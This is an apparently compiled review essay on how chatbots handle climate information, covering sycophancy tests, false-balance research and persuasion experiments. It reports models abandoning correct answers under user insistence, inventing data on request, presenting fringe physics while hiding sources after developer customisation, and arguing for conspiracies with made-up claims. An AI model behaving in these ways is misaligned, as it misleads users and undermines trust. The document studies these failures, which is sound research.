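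A scorer rated the answers for false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed close to zero whatever the user's attitude. Cheon then used a finer measure, the rate of phrases that assert the consensus. On climate, Llama's rate nearly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's rose by about half as much and its tone softened, while Mistral's rate hardly changed. Expressions of concern had almost no effect on any of the three, so the models were reacting specifically to scepticism rather than to any sign of the user's feelings.

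The tripling probably overstates what a reader would notice. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's answers, it picked the one given to the sceptic as firmer 63.6% of the time, against the 50% expected if there were no difference.

The "wrong reasons" in the title refer to Mistral. Cheon concludes that its answers stayed steady because it barely represented the user's scepticism internally. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the prompt had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon's explanation is plausible, but an experiment that directly altered Llama's internal activity to test whether such signals control the answers was inconclusive.

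Longer conversations gave less reassuring results. Over five turns, the user's messages grew more sceptical and ended up openly conspiratorial. Llama's average firmness barely changed, because it became firmer in correcting myths but less firm in stating facts. Some of its factual answers fell from the highest level of firmness to the lowest. Qwen weakened the most overall, which fits badly with Cheon's description of it as the model whose resistance should last. This part of the study used few test items, and Cheon presents it as a demonstration, not a precise estimate.

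### How both results can be true

The UNESCO study and Cheon's study applied different kinds of pressure. In most of Cheon's prompts, the user expressed doubt while asking the question, so the model had no earlier answer to withdraw. In the UNESCO test, the model answered first and the user then told it that it was wrong. Cheon measured how often a model used assertive language, while UNESCO checked whether the answer was still correct. A model could use stronger language with a sceptic at first and still give up a fact after several objections, as Llama's results over five turns suggest.

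The subject of the question probably matters too. Cheon used famous disputes, and the text that models train on contains many rebuttals of the best-known climate myths but far fewer arguments about the exact share of heat that the oceans have absorbed. EcoEval's results fit this explanation. On 20 simple yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy hardly changed when the user stated the wrong answer, but they gave way more often on numbers. If the explanation is right, chatbots should be firmest on the cause of warming and less firm on the details. But some models in the UNESCO test gave way even on a well-known fact about carbon dioxide.

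Answers sometimes improved when the user stated a mistaken belief. In EcoEval, Claude 4 Sonnet wrongly said no when asked whether deforestation produces more emissions than all passenger vehicles. When the user stated that wrong answer as a belief and asked for confirmation, Claude correctly disagreed. With only 20 questions, one changed answer moves a model's score by five points, so this may be little more than chance. Cheon also studied only small models and leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

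### Invented data and fringe sources

A chatbot can resist a user's false beliefs and still produce falsehoods on request. EcoEval asked its eight models to write tweets, newspaper articles or scientific papers that invented data or built false stories around common climate myths. Some requests called for denying human-caused climate change, and others for exaggerating it. Only Claude 4 Sonnet refused more than half the time.

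The models were somewhat more likely to exaggerate climate change than to deny it. They refused 17% of requests for denialist newspaper articles but only 9% of those for alarmist ones. The gap was similar for scientific papers, while refusal rates for tweets were nearly equal. These differences are small, and the more serious problem is that the models complied with most requests of both kinds. Inventing data also goes further than writing one side of a debate. A student's speech can use real arguments that sceptics make, but a made-up dataset has no purpose in public debate except to deceive, whether it shows temperatures falling or forecasts human extinction.

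Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed how a developer can make a chatbot present fringe science as fact to people who haven't asked for it. They worked with physics, not climate. They chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant from viXra, a website that hosts alternative theories. They uploaded each set to a custom version of ChatGPT and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the rest required no programming.

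Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question. The customised version scored no more than 2 on any question about gravitational waves, saying, for instance, that they were not ripples in spacetime. Its answers were still fluent and detailed, and the non-physicist authors could not have told them from correct ones without help. These errors came from the developer's customisation rather than from sycophancy towards a user, so a test that only measures how models handle objections would not detect them. KICLEI used a very similar method for its campaign chatbot. A group that wanted to promote solar theories of global warming could do the same with ten papers and an afternoon or two of work.

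Collins and colleagues also tested ordinary models with a false premise, asking several to write up a fictional discovery involving a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun. Such stars cannot exceed about 2.5 times the sun's mass, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. Climate questions can also contain false premises. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain why global warming stopped in 2016 has not disagreed with it, but an answer that accepts the premise would be just as false.

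The researchers' explanation is that scientists learn from colleagues which work to ignore, while language models depend on what is most common in their training text. Most text on physics is mainstream, so the most common answer is right. The same should hold for the cause of global warming, though sceptics have written far more about climate than viXra's contributors have about the fine structure constant. If the explanation is correct, chatbots should be less reliable on narrow subjects where contrarians wrote much of the available text.

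### Too certain about climate impacts

Models can also err toward alarm. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) describes a study that took statements about climate impacts, with their confidence ratings, from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate their confidence in the same statements, and the models generally gave higher ratings than the IPCC. The gap widened when the prompt told the models to answer as a climate scientist.

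Tamang calls this overestimating the impacts, but the study measured how certain the models' answers were, not how much damage they predicted. Even so, if the IPCC has medium confidence that warming has worsened some harm and a chatbot presents this as certain, the user doesn't learn that the evidence is incomplete. A chatbot that corrects sceptics for understating what scientists know should also avoid exaggerating it.

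The cause is less clear, because all the statements described impacts, and a model that was overconfident about everything would have produced the same pattern. *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, a doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong that reports the same kind of comparison, also contrasted models that overestimated with one that did not. The overestimating models associated climate concepts more strongly with risk, which supports the idea of a bias towards danger but doesn't show that these associations produced the ratings. A fairer test would add equally uncertain but reassuring statements and check whether the models overrate those too.

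### A preference for existing plans

Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada found a different bias in chatbots' climate advice, toward policies that already exist. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1 to 100%. They presented each version once as a new proposal and once as an existing policy, giving each of six chatbots 4,800 prompts. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026).

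DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, describes the models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. That figure is an odds ratio. In terms of probability, the average of 70% is only about twice the average of 34%. These averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the published figure probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the scenarios.

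The bias toward existing conditions does not always work against the climate. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot says no, which favours clean energy. But if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot says to keep it, which favours the birds. The researchers worry that a general preference for existing conditions would slow the move to cleaner energy, because most existing energy use produces high emissions. They found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. Some preference for existing policies is also reasonable, since changing a rule has drawbacks of its own.

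Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were buying them, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). An earlier study, summarised in EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, found that four chatbots' answers to environmental questions similarly favoured modest measures.

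Other results point the opposite way. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that language models expressed more environmental concern than the average German survey respondent. When asked to design a climate policy without further instructions, the models in EcoEval mostly chose measures that would cut emissions. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can express strong concern and still advise against changing a particular rule. They also concern attitudes and advice, so they shouldn't be combined with the factual tests to conclude that chatbots lean towards denial or alarm.

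### Telling evidence from insistence

A chatbot that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score in the UNESCO pressure test, because every challenged answer was right and every objection was empty or false. But it would be a bad source of information. A chatbot that gives the IPCC's 2013 range for climate sensitivity should update its answer if a user points to the narrower 2021 range, but not if the user just repeats "you're wrong" four times.

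A model has more reason to recheck an answer after a user objects if it often gets that type of question wrong. An objection is evidence of an error to the extent that users are more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of some type of question right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. One objection lowers the odds to 3 to 1, so the answer is still 75% likely to be right and the model should keep it. If the model gets only 75% right, roughly the best models' score for judging evidence, the same objection leaves a 50% chance that the answer is right, and the model has good reason to check its work.

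A user's objection gives a chatbot almost no reason to change its answer about the cause of global warming, because many people reject the correct answer. Repeating the objection adds nothing, since it comes from the same person for the same reasons. A claim to be a physicist adds a little at most, because the chatbot can't verify it and the user has not yet given a reason. A citation is harder to deal with, because a chatbot without web search can't confirm that a study exists, but refusing to consider any unfamiliar study would make it useless for recent research. It can say what the study would imply if the description is accurate, how that compares with the other evidence, and that it hasn't been able to check. A single new estimate might reasonably change its answer about climate sensitivity, but not about whether humans are causing the warming.

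Models can, to some extent, weigh advice by its quality. In the experiments behind *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), one model answered a question and then received advice from another. It changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate, as it should. But it was also influenced by whether it could see its first answer, which should not have mattered. When the advice contradicted that answer, the model changed it 85.0% of the time if it was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible.

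A better pressure test would therefore include wrong first answers as well as right ones, and sound objections as well as empty ones:

| What the user does | If the first answer was right | If the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees without a reason | Keep it and show the evidence | Check again, and correct any error found |
| Claims to be an expert | Keep it and ask for their reasons | Check again, and correct any error found |
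| Cites an invented study | Keep it and say the study is unconfirmed | Check again, without relying on the study |
| Cites real and relevant evidence | Keep it and explain how the evidence fits | Change it |

Researchers could summarise the results by taking the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when given sound evidence and subtracting the share of right answers that it abandons when a user merely insists it is wrong. A model that always gives in and a model that never changes its answers would both score 0 (1 − 1 and 0 − 0). Only a model that responds to evidence and ignores insistence would score close to 1. The UNESCO study estimates the second share at about a quarter for simple disagreement, but it does not estimate the first.

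As a control, researchers should also repeat the question without any objection and count how many answers change anyway. Real and invented studies should be alike in length and style, or a model could pass by detecting the style of the fakes. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, use dialogues on subjects including climate change to separate three other influences: a model's default opinion on a topic, its tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and the effect of whoever speaks first. A model that agrees that humans are causing the warming may be drawing on the science or just agreeing with the prompt, and presenting the opposite statement would help to show which.

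The objections should also come from both directions. Someone who insists that climate change will end humanity by 2030 offers no better evidence than someone who insists that the sun is causing the warming, and should be no more likely to change the chatbot's answer.

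## Does giving a fringe view equal standing mislead readers?

A chatbot's answer can contain no false statements and still leave a reader thinking that climate scientists are split. Critics of the news media described this problem long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have since measured how much it misleads people. Their experiments used news articles, film reviews and televised debates, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots.

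### How balance entered climate reporting

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, among them the New York Times and the Washington Post. They drew a sample of 636 from 3,543 news articles, leaving out editorials, letters and opinion columns. For the 340 articles that discussed the cause of the warming, they recorded how each one treated the human contribution:

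| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Presented it alone | 5.9% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised it | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubts about it | 6.2% |

The "other side" in these articles was the view that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. In 1995, for example, the Washington Post reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas. It then quoted a forecaster who expected that by 2000 the greenhouse theory would look like the century's biggest scientific blunder.

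In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution, but balanced accounts became dominant from 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The danger of fair and balance*, the writer Bill McKibben similarly recalls that reporters in the late 1980s simply talked to scientists, until the fossil fuel industry turned the subject into a partisan issue. Reporters also had a practical reason to quote both sides, since few had the time or expertise to check a scientific claim.

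Not all of this balance was false. Some of the balanced articles appeared when the IPCC itself was still cautious, since it did not write that the evidence "suggests" a human influence until 1996. Boykoff and Boykoff also counted balance about policy as bias. They found that 78% of the articles on what to do gave cautious and urgent action similar attention, and they objected because they believed scientists had agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their finding about the cause of warming, makes the fair criticism that they confused what the science says with what people ought to do.

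Boykoff and Boykoff's study doesn't propose silencing anyone, though the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* calls it a case for censorship. The institute had a stake, since Boykoff and Boykoff name it as one of the industry lobby groups that influenced US policy. A more serious limitation is that the study analysed newspapers rather than readers. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) points to surveys in which most Americans accepted the basic science despite years of balanced coverage.

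### The BBC's attempts to fix the problem

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the broadcaster's science coverage. His assessment is the main part of the Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). Jones praised the coverage overall but thought staff sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly, and climate change was his main example. When the programme Newsnight covered an inquiry that had upheld the honesty of a group of climate scientists, a prominent denier spoke first, last and longest.

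Jones also cited a 2010 poll that partly answers the point about surveys by showing that people can accept a finding and still underestimate how many experts accept it. Only one in five British people said that any climate change was not due to human activity, yet fewer than half thought scientists agreed that humans were causing it.

Some senior BBC figures were wary of closing the debate. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality, told Jones that the BBC should not end an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though they need not get equal time. Jones opposed exempting science from the impartiality rules, because opponents could then say the BBC had declared itself unwilling to accept criticism. The Trust concluded that programmes should avoid false balance without excluding critical opinion.

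This advice was hard to put into practice. In 2014 Jones complained that the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). In 2017 the radio programme Today interviewed Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group. Britain's broadcasting regulator later ruled that the programme had not sufficiently challenged him (Hickman, 2018, *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*).

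The BBC's guidance, *Climate Change*, is a four-page briefing that the director of news sent to staff in September 2018. It tells journalists that they don't need a "denier" for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the result of a football match, because "the referee has spoken." A denier may still appear if the interviewer knows enough to challenge them, and sceptics have a place in debates about policy or the speed of future change. The briefing also warns against exaggeration, such as the claim that we are doomed and can do nothing about it. But it may itself have exaggerated in saying that most climate scientists regard 2°C as the point at which warming could become irreversible. Ed Hawkins, the IPCC author, told Hickman that he did not agree there was such a consensus.

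### Experiments on readers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether opposing comments mislead people who also have exact figures on what experts think. In three online studies, each with 184 to 281 participants after exclusions, people estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five acclaimed and five with mixed reviews. Everyone saw how many critics had reviewed each film positively, negatively or in between. One group also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

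People who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less clearly between the acclaimed films and the others. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The excerpts lowered the average estimate for an acclaimed film by 1.6 to 4.9 points out of 100. The largest effect came from the study in which participants had to rate each excerpt first, so opposing comments may have more influence when people read them closely.

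Another study, with 393 participants, used real polls of leading economists. On one question, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on other questions, such as the effects of a higher minimum wage. Each participant saw the percentages for one question, and some also read a comment from each side. The comments made little difference on the divided questions. On the near-unanimous ones, they led people to rate the economists' agreement lower and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

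This effect was modest, explaining roughly 3% of the variation in the ratings of agreement. It was not statistically significant when people predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree. The comments may have given readers a general impression of conflict without much changing their grasp of the numbers.

The first experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* tested climate change, which Koehler didn't. Its 714 participants were chosen to resemble the US population, and all but a control group read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Before the article, some participants read about studies that had found 97% agreement, some read a warning about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake scientific debate, and some read both. Everyone then estimated how many climate scientists agree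 that humans are causing global warming.

| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| The article only | 63.5% |
| The warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97% statement, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered readers' estimate of scientific agreement by 5.4 points, or about 0.24 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. It had no significant effect on whether they accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policies. The control group's estimate was already 28 points too low, so false balance made an existing misunderstanding slightly worse. A chatbot that avoided false balance but never mentioned the level of agreement would leave most of that misunderstanding in place.

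### Does a statement of expert support undo the effect?

People who read the 97% statement before the article gave much higher estimates of expert agreement than people who read nothing. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) got a similar result with the order reversed. In their three experiments on climate change, contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view appeared beside them and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. The estimates did not fall among readers who then saw a statement about the weight of evidence, and some of these readers' estimates and beliefs moved closer to the science. The researchers suggest in Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) that journalists could use such statements to include fringe voices without making a consensus look controversial.

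Koehler's results seem to conflict with this because his study made a different comparison. Imundo and Rapp's result, like the 97% experiment, shows that a statement can more than make up for the harm done by an opposing view. Koehler compared people who saw only exact figures with people who also saw opposing comments, and found that the comments still misled people who had the figures. The 97% experiment doesn't show whether this also happens with climate change, because no group read the statement without the article. Such a group might have given an estimate well above 86.1%.

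Compared with saying nothing about expert agreement, including the statement fully undoes the effect, but compared with giving the statement alone, it probably does so only partly. This supports having a chatbot give a weight-of-evidence answer whenever a user asks about a fringe view. It also supports leaving out the sun when a user only asks what is causing the warming, because even a well-labelled objection may make scientists seem more divided than they are.

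How a chatbot words the expert consensus probably matters more than where it appears in the answer. Koehler found that putting the figures before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. He also cites research suggesting that a vague label, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", doesn't fully correct the impression of balance. "Nearly all climate scientists reject this" is therefore likely to work better than "this view is controversial", which would also be misleading.

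### Proportions, warnings and rebuttals

A chatbot could also try to convey the weight of evidence by giving the mainstream view more space. OpenAI's rule on proportionate attention supports this approach, and Koehler suggested that showing expert comments in proportion to their numbers might reduce the distortion. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested a version of this idea in three laboratory experiments with 887 participants, mostly German students.

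The students read about a made-up disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate in which a vaccine denier attacked the vaccine's safety. In some versions three supporters of the science faced three deniers, and in others five supporters faced one. The researchers measured attitudes to the vaccine before and after.

The debate reduced support for vaccination, and there was no consistent evidence that outnumbering the deniers helped. In the second and third experiments, at least 80% of participants correctly recalled how many people were on each side, so most had noticed the imbalance. But nobody told them what share of experts outside the studio held each view, and they may have thought the producers had just invited more people from one side. A chatbot that relied only on giving each view proportionate space could fail in the same way.

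A written warning about false balance before the debate helped only a little. In the second experiment, it explained about 2% to 4% of the variation in how much people's attitudes, confidence and intentions changed. In the third, it helped with confidence and intentions but had no significant effect on general attitudes. Rebutting the denier's arguments worked better, explaining 6 to 11% of the variation in the second experiment and 12 to 15% in the third. In six earlier experiments, reported in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) also found that leaving a denier unanswered did harm.

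A chatbot that describes the solar theory should therefore say how few experts accept it and explain what is wrong with it. For example, it could point out that the sun has changed the temperature far less than greenhouse gases have. This gives the user a reason to reject the theory even if they don't trust the experts.

### Doubts about the evidence

Other studies of false balance have had mixed results. In one that Koehler describes, mentioning other research with opposite results changed readers' views of how certain the science was, but a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In another, reading opposing articles made readers more uncertain about one scientific issue and less uncertain about a different one.

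Researchers also disagree about how much it helps to tell people about the consensus. Supporters of consensus messaging call perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because they think correcting it leads people to accept human-caused warming and then to support action. In the experiment with 714 people, the 97% statement greatly increased estimates of agreement and slightly increased trust in climate scientists, but did not significantly change acceptance of human-caused warming or support for climate policy. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes research on the opposite process, in which misinformation lowered both perceived consensus and belief in human-caused warming in a sample of 755 people. A smaller experiment had found weaker knock-on effects.

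Some people may react against the message. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* mentions an earlier study in which strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate change after hearing about the consensus, although other studies found similar effects across the political spectrum. The message can also fail when someone directly attacks the consensus. In another study the paper cites, text from the Oregon Petition, which claims more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees, cancelled out the benefit of consensus information.

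These objections apply more strongly to a persuasion campaign than to a chatbot's answer. The answer is meant to inform, so it succeeds if a user learns that nearly all climate scientists agree, even if the user still opposes a carbon tax. A chatbot that stated the consensus mainly to increase support for a policy would be harder to defend.

In the 714-person experiment, the warning also lowered trust in contrarian scientists. That helps when the contrarians are wrong, but a similar warning could turn people against a dissenter who is right. Jones gives the example of the Australian researchers who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when most people blamed stress, and who later won a Nobel Prize. A warning about false balance would also mislead readers on a question where experts still disagree, such as climate sensitivity.

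Leaving out a well-known objection also has risks. A user who has read that the sun is causing the warming may suspect that the company is hiding something if its chatbot never mentions the claim. Jones expected a similar reaction from the BBC's critics to a special rule for science. The omission may also leave users unprepared for misinformation. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, people resist misinformation better after seeing a weakened version with a rebuttal than after reading only accurate information. When a user raises an objection, or is likely to meet it soon, it makes sense for the chatbot to mention and answer it.

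### How far this applies to chatbots

None of these experiments used a chatbot. In a news article, readers can see that a reporter has quoted two people who disagree. A chatbot usually summarises both positions in the same confident voice, often without naming anyone. Leaving out the speakers might weaken the effect, since Koehler notes that individual comments tend to influence people more than statistics do. But it also removes clues about who is speaking and how much they know. Imundo and Rapp found that contrarian claims did harm regardless of the source's expertise, so hiding the source is unlikely to solve the problem.

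Chatbot users have asked a question, so they may read the answer more closely than people paid to read an article. Koehler's largest effect on film ratings came when participants had to pay attention to the opposing excerpts, so false balance could be more misleading in a chatbot's answer than in a newspaper. But close readers might also pay more attention to a clear statement about expert support.

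The biggest difference between a newspaper and a chatbot is that a chatbot user can ask follow-up questions, such as how many scientists share the dissenter's view. That helps only if the user suspects that the two sides are unequal, and someone who has just read an answer that gives them equal standing has little reason to. The first answer should therefore include how much scientific support each view has. A chatbot may also repeat a false claim many times in a long conversation, even if only to correct it. ANU's *‘Fuel to the fire’* reports research in which repetition made both sceptical and scientific claims seem truer, even to people who accepted climate science. A chatbot can avoid some of this effect by restating the scientific finding instead of the myth in later replies.

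The climate experiments on false balance also tested only views that reject or play down the science, not claims that exaggerate the danger. If opposing comments push readers towards a midpoint, as Koehler suggests they might, setting the IPCC's findings beside a prediction of imminent human extinction would make readers too pessimistic. Researchers could test both kinds of claim by randomly giving people different chatbot answers: the finding alone, the finding with a statement of support, two sides at equal length, two sides with that statement, or two sides with the statement and a rebuttal. They would need to ask participants what share of scientists they think agree, whether the answer seemed to hide anything, and, a few weeks later, what they remember. Including a question experts haven't settled would show whether any of the answers made people too certain.

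## Can a chatbot change a climate sceptic's mind, and should it try?

A chatbot can respond to the particular reason someone gives for doubting climate science, while a newspaper prints the same article for every reader. In several experiments, people who talked to a chatbot moved towards the scientific view, although the change was often small and much of it faded within weeks. The researchers had usually told the chatbot to persuade, and whether a company should want its product to do that is a separate question.

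### Conversations about climate change

One of the earliest studies gave the chatbot no such instruction. For *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) had 3,290 people talk to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. In the climate group, the quarter who least accepted the science beforehand moved towards it by 0.2 points more than everyone else on a five-point scale. They also enjoyed the conversation less and were less willing to recommend the chatbot. The study had no control group, so part of the difference may be regression to the mean. People with extreme scores on a first test tend to score closer to the average on a second, even without a conversation in between.

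Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, used a stronger design. They first asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change. Of the 1,947 who named one (a count from an earlier version of the paper), 15% thought the causes were natural, 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about what climate policies would do to the economy. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a conversation with a model told to address their reservation, a conversation about something else, or a standard message about the scientific consensus.

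The conversation about the reservation substantially weakened people's conviction in it, while the consensus message had no significant effect. Both slightly improved general attitudes to climate science and action. The conversation increased willingness to make sacrifices and donations to a climate charity more than the message did. It also worked on Republicans, though less well than on Democrats and independents. About 35 to 40% of the effect remained after a month.

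Only about 290 of these people, before the split into three groups, gave natural causes as their main reservation. Others felt overwhelmed, which is not a factual mistake, or worried about costs, which may be justified. The average result therefore combines the effects of correcting errors and persuading people on policy. The consensus message unsurprisingly did little for these reservations, since knowing that scientists agree on the cause of warming doesn't reduce the cost of a carbon tax.

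Hornsey and colleagues recruited climate sceptics specifically, and their results were weaker. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (2025) describes two experiments, with 949 and 333 participants. After a short conversation with ChatGPT, sceptics were slightly less confident in their original views and slightly more willing to act. Only the second experiment found a reduction in climate scepticism more generally, and it did not last. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference. The researchers consider chatbots "no silver bullet", according to *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, a summary by the Australian science news service Scimex.

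According to *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026), the two studies used different comparisons. Hornsey's team compared the conversation with reading a press release about a climate science report, which is a tougher test than comparing it with a chat about something irrelevant. They also found that the effect on scepticism had disappeared after two weeks. Their study is the better guide to how committed sceptics respond.

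Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change and wanted to know which personal actions cut emissions most. Participants who used a chatbot supplied with climate data and told to personalise its advice ranked the actions more accurately than those who got no help, but not significantly more accurately than those who searched the web. The chatbot increased intentions to take high-impact actions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the web search, but support for climate policies didn't change. Like most of this research, the study measured what people said they would do. The donations in Czarnek's study are the closest any of these climate experiments came to measuring behaviour.

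Two other studies looked at people using ChatGPT to check climate claims. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 149 American students in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*. The students' misconceptions about climate averaged 2.20 on a seven-point scale both before and after, but they had few to begin with. Their support for climate action rose from 5.58 to 5.81. The study had no control group, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused the rise.

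In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked US adults to rate the credibility of climate claims and of ChatGPT's responses to them. The ratings depended mainly on the person, and were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change closely, knew ChatGPT well or were younger. Wang didn't measure whether people changed their minds, but the pattern suggests that sceptics may be the least inclined to believe an accurate answer, even though they have the most to learn from it.

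### What the conspiracy experiments add

Much of this work builds on research into conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in *Science* in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than most corrections achieve.

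The same three researchers have since tried to find out why. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers, whose average belief started at about 82 out of 100:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model persuades with evidence | 10.9 |
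| Told the model to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a reliable difference. The experiment was designed to detect gaps of about six or seven points, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points between the other versions. Most participants remained believers. In the unchanged version, 16.5% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it.

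In a second experiment, with 903 people, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. So one good answer can have most of the effect of a full conversation, provided it addresses the reasons the person gave.

An untailored list of facts reduces belief much less than a conversation does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Conversations reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat and about 6 points more than a static list of known facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman in the Trump case, so the model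 relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until more was known. The same approach would suit an open climate question, where a chatbot can explain why nobody has a settled answer.

The longer-term evidence from these experiments is mixed. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation did not significantly affect conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though belief in conspiracies in general was slightly lower afterwards.

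### Why the method also works for false claims

The proposed explanation is that a language model can draw on far more relevant facts than any human debater. Someone who doubts human-caused warming because of medieval warmth needs a different answer from someone who distrusts weather stations, and few people could answer both well without preparation. In the climate study by Czarnek and colleagues, the model mainly presented facts. It rarely appealed to people's values or to sources from their own group, and when it did, their beliefs changed less.

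But a person in the middle of a conversation can't check whether each fact is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the consequences with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Some talked to a model told to argue against the theory, and others to a model told to argue for it. Except in the third row of this table, the researchers allowed the models to make things up:

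| Model | Belief when told to argue for the theory | Belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

People who heard the case for the conspiracy in the first experiment rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against. GPT-5.2 was an exception to the pattern in the table. It mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. These models are all at least several months old, so the differences between companies may no longer hold. But the results show that developers can make a model much harder to misuse.

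Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. Belief in the conspiracies still rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, because the model could select true facts and leave out the context. A chatbot could do the same with climate change. It could truthfully tell someone that the climate has always changed, that some climate models overestimate warming and that the number of hurricanes shows no clear trend, and leave them doubting that humans are causing the warming.

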